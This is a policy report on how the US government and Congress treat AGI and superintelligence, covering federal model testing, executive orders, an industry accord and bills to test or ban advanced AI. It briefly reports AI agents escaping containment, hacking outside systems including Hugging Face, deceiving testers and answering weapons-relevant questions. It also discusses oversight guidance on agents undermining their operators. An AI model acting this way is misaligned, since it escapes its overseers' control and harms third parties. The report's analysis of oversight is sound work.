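A government share in the labs' results would be good evidence that it was aiming at AGI only if the share depended on AGI. Private contracts can include such a condition. Under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft reached in October 2025, an independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights would change once the panel did so. A government that wanted AGI could negotiate a similar clause, such as one giving it access to the first system that passed the panel's review. With the 5% stake that Altman proposed,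 the public would own shares and could profit as much from chatbot subscriptions as from AGI.

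## Government testing of the most capable models

The federal government tests some frontier models, though it has no equivalent of the independent panel that would verify an AGI claim by OpenAI. Its choice of tests suggests which abilities officials think AI might soon have. Even a government that did not want to build AGI would need tests if it expected a company to build it. Without them, officials would have to take the company's word on whether a new model could hack a power grid unaided or do the work of its own developers.

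Government testers also have some advantages over the companies. OpenAI, which wants Congress to require federal evaluations, points out that no private company has the government's classified intelligence, secure computers or expertise in nuclear, biological and chemical defense. A company may know how its model answers a question about nerve agents but not whether a recipe in the answer would work.

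### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which can't make companies follow its standards. Congress hadn't created the institute or given it powers of its own, so it could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the institute access to major models before and after release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and other companies agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

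The department had created the institute and could therefore change it. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". After Trump's order on the term "Super Intelligence", the same NIST office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The center is very small for its task. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The center's budget is about a quarter of 1% of what federal agencies spend on AI research. In April 2026 the center got a new director, who lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

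Members of Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, two former officials told AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

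Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others told AP that working closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The budget is the better clue to how officials think about AGI. If they expected machines to match people at most cognitive work within a few years, they would presumably want to spend more than $10 million on public testing, although the intelligence agencies may be doing more in secret.

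### What the center tests for

The institute's tasks under Biden's NSM-25 included testing for the dangers most closely connected with AGI, namely autonomous harm and automated AI development. Its staff did some of this work in 2024, when they and their British colleagues tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Besides biology and hacking tasks, they gave the model machine-learning programs to improve. A model that does this well could in principle help build its successor.

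The Commerce Department's 2025 announcement of the new name shifted the emphasis to "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assigned the center to assess foreign models, including for hidden back doors, which explains the evaluations of Chinese models. The announcement did not mention loss of control or AI that automates AI research.

DualChem, a recent benchmark that the center developed with the data company Scale AI, fits this narrower remit. It has 600 questions that a legitimate chemist might ask, but whose answers could also help someone make a weapon. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models were right about half the time, and the best about two-thirds of the time. More worryingly, they usually answered even when they had recognised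 a question as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

The center returned to the problem of loss of control after the summer's hacking incidents. In October 2026 it issued guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on AI agents that act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises the ten voluntary practices for developers, which include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down undesired behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government. The guidance should help a company respond to an incident, but it doesn't measure how likely a particular model is to cause one.

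### Executive Order 14409

Trump's main order on testing relies on the security agencies more than on the center, which it does not name. He signed it, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Anthropic had by then limited its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to a small group of partners such as technology companies and banks, as Fortune (2026) explained. The order uses a similar system of trusted partners and lets the government go first:

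1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model is above the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
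4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get the model early, so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

For example, if a laboratory planned to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 May and the NSA had designated the model, government testers could have it from 1 April. The laboratory would decide when to release it to the public.

The government therefore gets access only if a model scores high on hacking and its developer volunteers. A model that could do most office work but was poor at finding software flaws would not be covered, while a specialised hacking tool might be. A system close to AGI would probably be good at hacking too, so the threshold might cover it, but the benchmark would not measure whether the system could automate AI research or replace most workers.

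The government cannot use the order to delay a release. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Trump gives his reason in the first section, where he attributes America's lead partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. He would also have had trouble creating a licensing system alone, since no law clearly lets agencies approve AI models. The clause stops agencies from using this part of the order as a basis for licensing, but it doesn't bind Congress or a later president.

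BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May asked for more than the final order, allowing up to 90 days of access, and that some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14. PPC Land reports that Trump delayed signing after objections from the industry and David Sacks. It also describes the logic of the final order as identical to that of Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked. The two orders share a purpose but work differently.

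| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under the order | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | A high score on a classified hacking benchmark |
| What the government gets | Notice of the training run and the company's safety test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| Can a developer refuse? | No | Yes |

Newsday reported that Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the new order but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled". His complaint is fair, though officials will probably learn more by testing a model than by reading its developer's report.

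The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not publish the framework or say when companies would start using it (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September, when a group of advocates asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

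Some secrecy makes sense because developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published benchmark, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She wants the assessments checked by federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that don't depend on AI companies for money. She also notes that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that developers can do little to challenge a designation based on a classified record.

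Companies may also feel less free to refuse than the order implies. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), asks whether the government could use its early access to win concessions from developers. TechTarget has similar doubts about companies that sell to federal agencies. These worries are reasonable after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day he renamed AI, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

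Each company promised four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with them.

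The first promise deals with loss of control more directly than Executive Order 14409 does. It covers what a model might do on its own during training, while the order's benchmark measures the model's hacking ability, regardless of who directs it.

A company that broke these promises would face no legal penalty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different checks.

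The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the accord with the voluntary commitments Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. It also warns that the companies' meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

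By November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance, according to Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa*. The Super Intelligence Force has since agreed on dates with the companies for only some of the controls.

### Talks with China

Four days before the accord, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China. The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely apart from the name. The two countries would discuss AI's risks and benefits, hold their next exchange in or by November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

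The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on why a channel between Washington and Beijing might matter. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure on their own, as OpenAI's agents had done elsewhere, Washington would need a way to assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. The channel would help only if Beijing believed the message. The investor Stephen Wu said its value would also depend on what the governments count as an incident and who answers at each end.

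Trump and Xi met again on 18 and 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. No written statement from the talks included that agreement. It is unclear whether the Dialogue held a separate session in November or whether the incident channel is working yet.

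### How much Washington relies on the companies' word

There is a good case that Washington now takes very advanced AI more seriously than it did in early 2025. Trump began his term by revoking Biden's reporting rule. By late 2026 he had put the NSA in charge of identifying dangerous models and was discussing AI incidents with Xi. He gave the NSA that role over the objections of Sacks, one of his closest advisers on AI, although Sacks's side got the access period cut.

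Critics answer that the government still depends on what companies choose to tell it. AP contrasts this with car safety, where federal testers crash the cars themselves, publish the results and set standards. For AI, officials test the models that companies provide, publish little and cannot require changes.

The government depends heavily on AI companies to disclose incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department about the 20 visa applications from its testing, 19 from August and one from May. The Super Intelligence Force then declared that AI companies had to report and fix such incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It called this a national security obligation, but its statement mentioned no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). A week later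 Jay Clayton was still describing mandatory reports as under consideration, so the demand probably had no legal force. The government apparently learned of the May application from Anthropic itself, five months later.

The critics are right about the accord and incident reports, but only partly right about Executive Order 14409, because once a company hands over a model, the NSA can test it without relying on the company's own results. The company still decides whether to hand it over, which is the order's weak point. The administration could have pushed harder, as it did the same month when it restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's best model, so its reliance on voluntary participation is at least partly a choice.

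Most of these measures also address dangers that existing models pose, especially hacking. An official who expected AGI soon would want early warning that a model could do an AI researcher's job, because progress might then speed up sharply. The institute ran such tests in 2024. If the center or the NSA still runs them, the results are not public, so outsiders rely mainly on what the laboratories report about themselves.

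## AGI and superintelligence in Congress

Congress could require testing of frontier models. It could also make AGI a national goal, which neither president has done, and fund it. Its record on AI since 2023 consists of hearings, bills and a small amount of enacted law. Hearings show what members worry about, although committee chairs pick the witnesses and asking a question commits nobody to anything. Bills show what their sponsors would do if they had the votes. Members introduce more than 10,000 bills in each two-year Congress, but only the few hundred that become law bind agencies and companies.

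### What witnesses told the Senate in 2023 and 2024

Sam Altman first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee, read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in his answer.

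Gary Marcus, who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said he most feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. He proposed a new agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability. Marcus thought AGI would eventually replace a large share of human jobs but told the senators that AGI was not close.

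The same subcommittee heard more direct warnings on 25 July. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said that human-level AI might be a couple of decades away, and possibly only a few years. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described AGI as the field's goal and valued it at more than $13 quadrillion, which he said would make it hard for companies to stop. Dario Amodei of Anthropic focused on a nearer danger, that AI might help people make biological weapons within two or three years. Senators could act on his warning more easily than on the other two because it concerned a recognisable kind of crime and came with a time frame.

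That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums with executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. One of the last was partly about "doomsday scenarios". The organisers published participants' written statements but no transcripts, so the forums provide little evidence of what senators themselves asked or believed.

In May 2024, Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap with a $32 billion spending target for AI. They noted that there was no wide agreement on what AGI is or on when someone could claim to have achieved it. They asked the relevant committees to work with experts to define it better, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then design a policy. The senators did not ask anyone to build AGI, though they wanted far more money for AI research.

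Former insiders testified at the last of these Senate hearings, on 17 September 2024. Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board, said the biggest gap between people inside and outside the AI companies concerned AGI, which outsiders tended to dismiss as science fiction or marketing while the companies treated it as a serious goal. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, thought someone might build AGI in as little as three years. Both had left or lost their posts at OpenAI, which gave them some reason to be critical, but their account of the company's goal matched its charter.

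### From safety to the race with China

By 2025 the committees were asking different questions. The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on 8 May, titled "Winning the AI Race", was about chips, electricity and exports, with AGI at most a side issue. The chair, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, asked the witnesses whether America or China was ahead. Altman, who had asked for a licensing agency two years earlier, now said that requiring government approval before a company released a powerful model would be disastrous for the American lead. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the committee that the race would depend mostly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted.

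On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that transformative AI could arrive by the end of 2026. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country that lost control of its own AI, including the United States, could end up creating an independent superintelligent actor that every other country would have to deal with. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, distinguished a race for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted America to win, from a race to superintelligence that nobody could be sure of controlling.

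Members of Congress who say that America must win the AI race could mean either of Beall's races, and most don't say which. But at the hearing, the people who discussed AGI described it mainly as a hazard.

Members had trouble getting AI executives to appear in 2026. In August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the Texas Democrat Greg Casar led 18 members in asking Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They complained in their letter, published by Casar's House office in *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI. The most prominent AI hearings at the end of the year were instead about a scandal over chip sales to China, for which Jensen Huang of Nvidia was due before House and Senate panels in early December.

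### The law that names AGI

Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-wrote the 2024 roadmap, introduced a bill in July 2025 to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon (U.S. Congress (2025)). According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, the bill defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. This was roughly the definition the roadmap had asked for.

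Congress enacted a version of the idea that December as section 1535 of the defense act for fiscal 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), has a vaguer title and defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. When the compromise text came out, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) relied on IBM's definition of AGI, which requires AI to match people across any task, whereas Rounds had required it to match them across only most tasks.

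Thirteen senior officials sit on the committee by virtue of their posts, including the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who share the chair. Emil Michael and Cameron Stanley are members too. Congress gave the committee six duties, four of which mention AGI:

- It has to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that now exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence".
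- It has to forecast the development of technologies that could lead to AGI. The list ranges from current frontier models to chips modelled on the brain.
- It has to assess what America's adversaries are doing with AI, including whether they are pursuing AGI.
- It has to develop ways to defend against an adversary that uses advanced AI, including AGI.

The other two duties are to analyse how "advanced or general purpose" AI would affect commanders, and to develop a strategy for adopting it with guardrails that let people override it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, treats these duties as covering AGI as well. That is a natural reading, but a Pentagon lawyer could also apply "general purpose" to the chatbots on GenAI.mil. Because the law does not define the term, the committee could spend much of its time on models that the armed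 forces already have.

None of the committee's six duties involves building AGI, and Congress gave it no staff or budget. Congress asked the Pentagon to get ready in case the United States or a rival develops AGI. Under the four tests, this counts as preparation. This is the closest enacted law comes to making AGI an objective, but it only makes AGI a topic for a committee to study.

It is unclear whether the committee has met. The law required the defense secretary to set it up by 1 April 2026 and its members to meet at least once every three months. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of either, though they note that this isn't necessarily alarming because the Pentagon doesn't have to announce either. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days.

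The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. Even if the members began on time, they will have met only three or four times before then. Basumallik and colleagues worry that busy officials will hand the work to subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress but puts off the difficult disagreements. The committee dissolves 11 months later, at the end of 2027, and the law doesn't require it to deliver anything specific in that time.

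The Pentagon's priorities are another reason for doubt. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Under Section 1535, his deputy is supposed to develop guardrails for systems more powerful than any in use. The deputy can still do so, but probably won't propose many while Hegseth puts speed first.

The same defense act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many about adoption. One creates secure "sandboxes" where staff with little technical skill can try AI tools. Another requires a standard way of assessing the models the Pentagon uses, which isn't due until June 2027. The steering committee is the only provision that Basumallik and colleagues connect with AGI.

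### A compulsory test, with nationalisation as an option

In September 2025 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had sat beside him at the 2023 hearings, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Its opening section describes AI as advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". The two senators thus treated something close to AGI as likely and asked how the government should respond.

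They proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department. Any company that developed a model using more than 10²⁶ training operations would have to take part, and hand over the model's code, training data and weights if the energy secretary asked for them. Testers would look for loss of control, attempts by the model to deceive its operators, and signs that it could be used as a weapon. A company that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

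The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, which is small next to the $1.4 trillion of computing that OpenAI had committed to buy, or about $175 billion a year. A court could impose a larger fine, but a company that thought it was months from AGI might decide to pay. The ban on release would hurt more, because a company can't earn much from a model it can't sell.

The bill bans release only by developers who don't participate or don't supply information, so a developer who cooperated fully could still release a model that did very badly in the tests. The bill would have produced evidence for Congress, which was its stated purpose, and left the decision about licensing for later.

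Within 360 days the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would also draw up options for "preventing or managing" artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill lists "potential nationalization" among them. Leopold Aschenbrenner's government project would also have brought the laboratories under state direction, but its purpose was to reach superintelligence first, whereas nationalisation under the bill would be a possible means of controlling it. A government that took over the laboratories to manage superintelligence might well finish building it, so the two proposals are closer in practice than their motives suggest.

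Some of the bill's definitions are loose. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where an AI system acts contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes three paragraphs when asked for two, as well as agents that break out of a test environment. The definition of superintelligence is narrower but unusual, and is easiest to understand alongside the others that members of Congress have proposed.

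| Text | Term | Compared with people | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds bill, July 2025 | AGI | Potential to match or exceed them at most cognitive tasks | None in the published summary |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Artificial superintelligence | Matches or exceeds them in most domains or tasks | Must also work autonomously for long periods and be potentially able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control |
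| Sanders-Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | Artificial superintelligence | Matches or exceeds them across a broad range of domains or tasks | Alternatively, able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| Sanders-Casar bill, 23 September 2026 | Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds them in most domains | Alternatively, able to destroy or disempower humanity |

Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of "superintelligence" only requires a system to match people, so it describes AGI with two dangerous properties added, the ability to run unsupervised and the ability to rewrite itself. A system with both properties that was as capable as a good professional in most fields would qualify, though it would fall far short of the usual research definition of superintelligence. Members who debate a "superintelligence" bill may therefore be arguing about a much nearer technology than the word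 suggests.

### The proposal to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, described a ban on AI that matches people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The same day, OpenAI's president suggested that Astra might count as AGI, and a prosecutor could have made a fair case that it also met Sanders's standard for superintelligence. By the time Sanders introduced the bill on 23 September, the sponsors had narrowed the definition to AI that exceeds people across most domains. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New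 Federal Agency*, the Orlando Advocate's repost of their press release, has the newer wording.

The Senate bill is S. 5493. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that Casar formally introduced its House counterpart, H.R. 10538, the next day. Three parts of the bill would affect companies at different times.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. It would also cover weaker systems with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In practice, this provision may matter more than the ban on superintelligence itself. Researchers have caught existing models deceiving people in tests, so its effect would depend on how strong a tendency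 to deceive the regulator required. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes superintelligence itself as including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. These abilities sound more like precursor characteristics than like superintelligence as the sponsors' release defines it. If they are precursor characteristics, the ban would cover a model that hacked as OpenAI's agents did in July, even if it did not outperform people at anything else.

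The pause would start immediately. It would cover AI trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and the new department's secretary would adjust the number every year. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Much of the industry's work since then would fall under the pause. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or release any they had been holding back. As described, the pause might prevent a company that discovered a dangerous flaw in a released model from retraining the model to fix it.

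The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. That could take years. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and it opened the following March, but it was able to absorb 22 existing agencies. An administration that opposed the law would still have to staff the new department to end the pause, because neglecting the department would keep the pause in force.

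Companies would then submit plans before developing an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", and others could be barred from the AI industry for ten years.

The sponsors' best argument is that the companies have already accepted the principle. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Bernie Sanders's Senate office, quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if a model outpaced their safeguards. Sanders and Casar add that OpenAI took almost two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out. A promise to stop after losing control offers little protection if the company can't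 tell that it has lost control.

Opponents warn that America would lose its competitive position under a pause, and some, including people in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Casar replied that no other industry gets to regulate itself according to its own tolerance for risk. His reply addresses the preference for voluntary commitments but not the concern about China, which could keep training models while American laboratories waited for a department to hire its staff.

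Even some people who fear superintelligence did not fully support the bills. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that a "more measured approach" was needed. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee and the House bill to the Oversight and Government Reform Committee, and neither has become law.

Whether or not the bill passes, it is evidence that some American politicians do not share the AI laboratories' goal of building superintelligence. Its sponsors take superintelligence as seriously as any AI company does, but they conclude that nobody should be allowed to build it.

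### The FRONTIER Act and AI that improves AI

A less drastic approach has more support. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, whose first title covers frontier AI governance. The same month Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan as co-author. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

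According to Crowell & Moring, the act would require developers to report incidents, hire independent auditors and keep assessing their models for safety. It would also let the commerce secretary issue an "emergency order" to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The power over internal use matters because the trouble in the summer of 2026 came from models that companies were still testing. Trump's June order does not allow officials to stop a model.

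Trahan has been rewriting the bill since the election. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Recursive self-improvement is easier to write rules about than AGI. A company may not know whether its model matches people at most cognitive work, but it does know whether the model is designing the next one, how much computing power goes to that, and how closely people are checking. Lawmakers also have a reason to care about self-improvement however AGI is defined, since a laboratory that automated its own research could move too fast for regulators to follow. It is hard to decide how much AI involvement should trigger a rule, because programmers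 already use AI to write code, and a rule that covered every contribution by a model would cover the whole industry.

Several members have proposed stricter treatment. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat and a co-sponsor of the Sanders-Casar bill, reportedly plans a Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails were in place. Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming Democratic senator from Michigan, wants to ban both recursive self-improvement and superintelligence. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has drafted a framework that would require companies to report unsafe cases. Trahan's reported version, which includes disclosure and audits, is the closest to OpenAI's own request that officials monitor progress toward self-improving AI.

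In November, members of both parties also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran lead the caucus, which began with more than two dozen members. As an informal group, it can't issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor. It plans to help write AI bills and to act as a rapid-response team when AI systems malfunction, using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. This is useful, if rather makeshift, because Congress would otherwise learn about such incidents mostly from the companies or the press.

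### How many texts name AGI

The table lists AI bills, amendments and defense provisions from 2023 to 2026 whose text or published summary refers to AGI or artificial superintelligence. The list isn't based on a full-text search of every bill from those years. Such a search would probably find more introduced bills, but it would be less likely to find another enacted one.

| Text | Stage | Term | How the sponsors treat it |
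|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds bill for a Pentagon committee, S. 2604 (2025) | Introduced | AGI | Something to study and prepare for |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 (2025) | Introduced | Superintelligence | A threat to test for |
| Defense act for fiscal 2026, section 1535 | Enacted | AGI | Something to study and prepare for |
| Harrigan amendment to a House defense bill (2026) | Offered | AGI | Something to prepare for |
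| Sanders bill, S. 5493 (2026) | Introduced | Superintelligence | A threat to ban |
| Casar bill, H.R. 10538 (2026) | Introduced | Superintelligence | A threat to ban |

In June 2026, Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, used the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* to propose an AGI preparedness initiative at the Pentagon.

One of the six texts in the table is law. The Sanders and Casar bills are the same proposal in two chambers, so the table contains five distinct proposals. Three treat AGI as something the military should be ready for, and two treat superintelligence as a threat. None makes AGI a national goal or calls for a Manhattan-style programme like the one the US-China Commission proposed.

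Members of both parties talk about AGI and superintelligence, but in different settings. Republicans have mostly raised AGI in defense bills, out of concern about what China might do with it. The proposals against superintelligence come from the left wing of the Democratic caucus and from Hawley, a populist Republican. All of these groups believe the technology might be real, which puts them closer to the AI laboratories' view of the future than David Sacks was in 2025.

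The bills that attract large majorities deal with more ordinary matters than AGI. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers. Members could support it regardless of their views on AGI.

### What the November 2026 election changes

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats when they take over in January 2027. Every bill that has not passed by then lapses, including the Sanders-Casar ban, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The outgoing Congress may still pass its defense act with the chip export bills in it.

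In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on their choice. The question combined the two subjects, and on the same day voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. A voter angry about an electricity bill may have no view on superintelligence, so members who campaigned against data centers have a clear mandate to act on them but a less certain one to regulate frontier models.

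Voting rules also limit what the new majorities can do. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, as he probably would a pause on AI, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. With every member voting, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. That much support is out of reach for a ban on superintelligence unless something frightening happens, but it might be possible for incident reporting. A bipartisan group of ten House members had urged their leaders in September to fast-track AI oversight bills, citing the agents that had escaped (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

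Democrats also disagree about where AI belongs in Congress. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined to rule out a select panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one because it would take work away from them. In the Senate, Schumer kept his post as Democratic leader on 1 December by defeating Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said what he thinks of that idea. If the subject stays divided among the existing committees, AGI will probably remain a small part of agendas focused on other subjects, as it was in the defense act.

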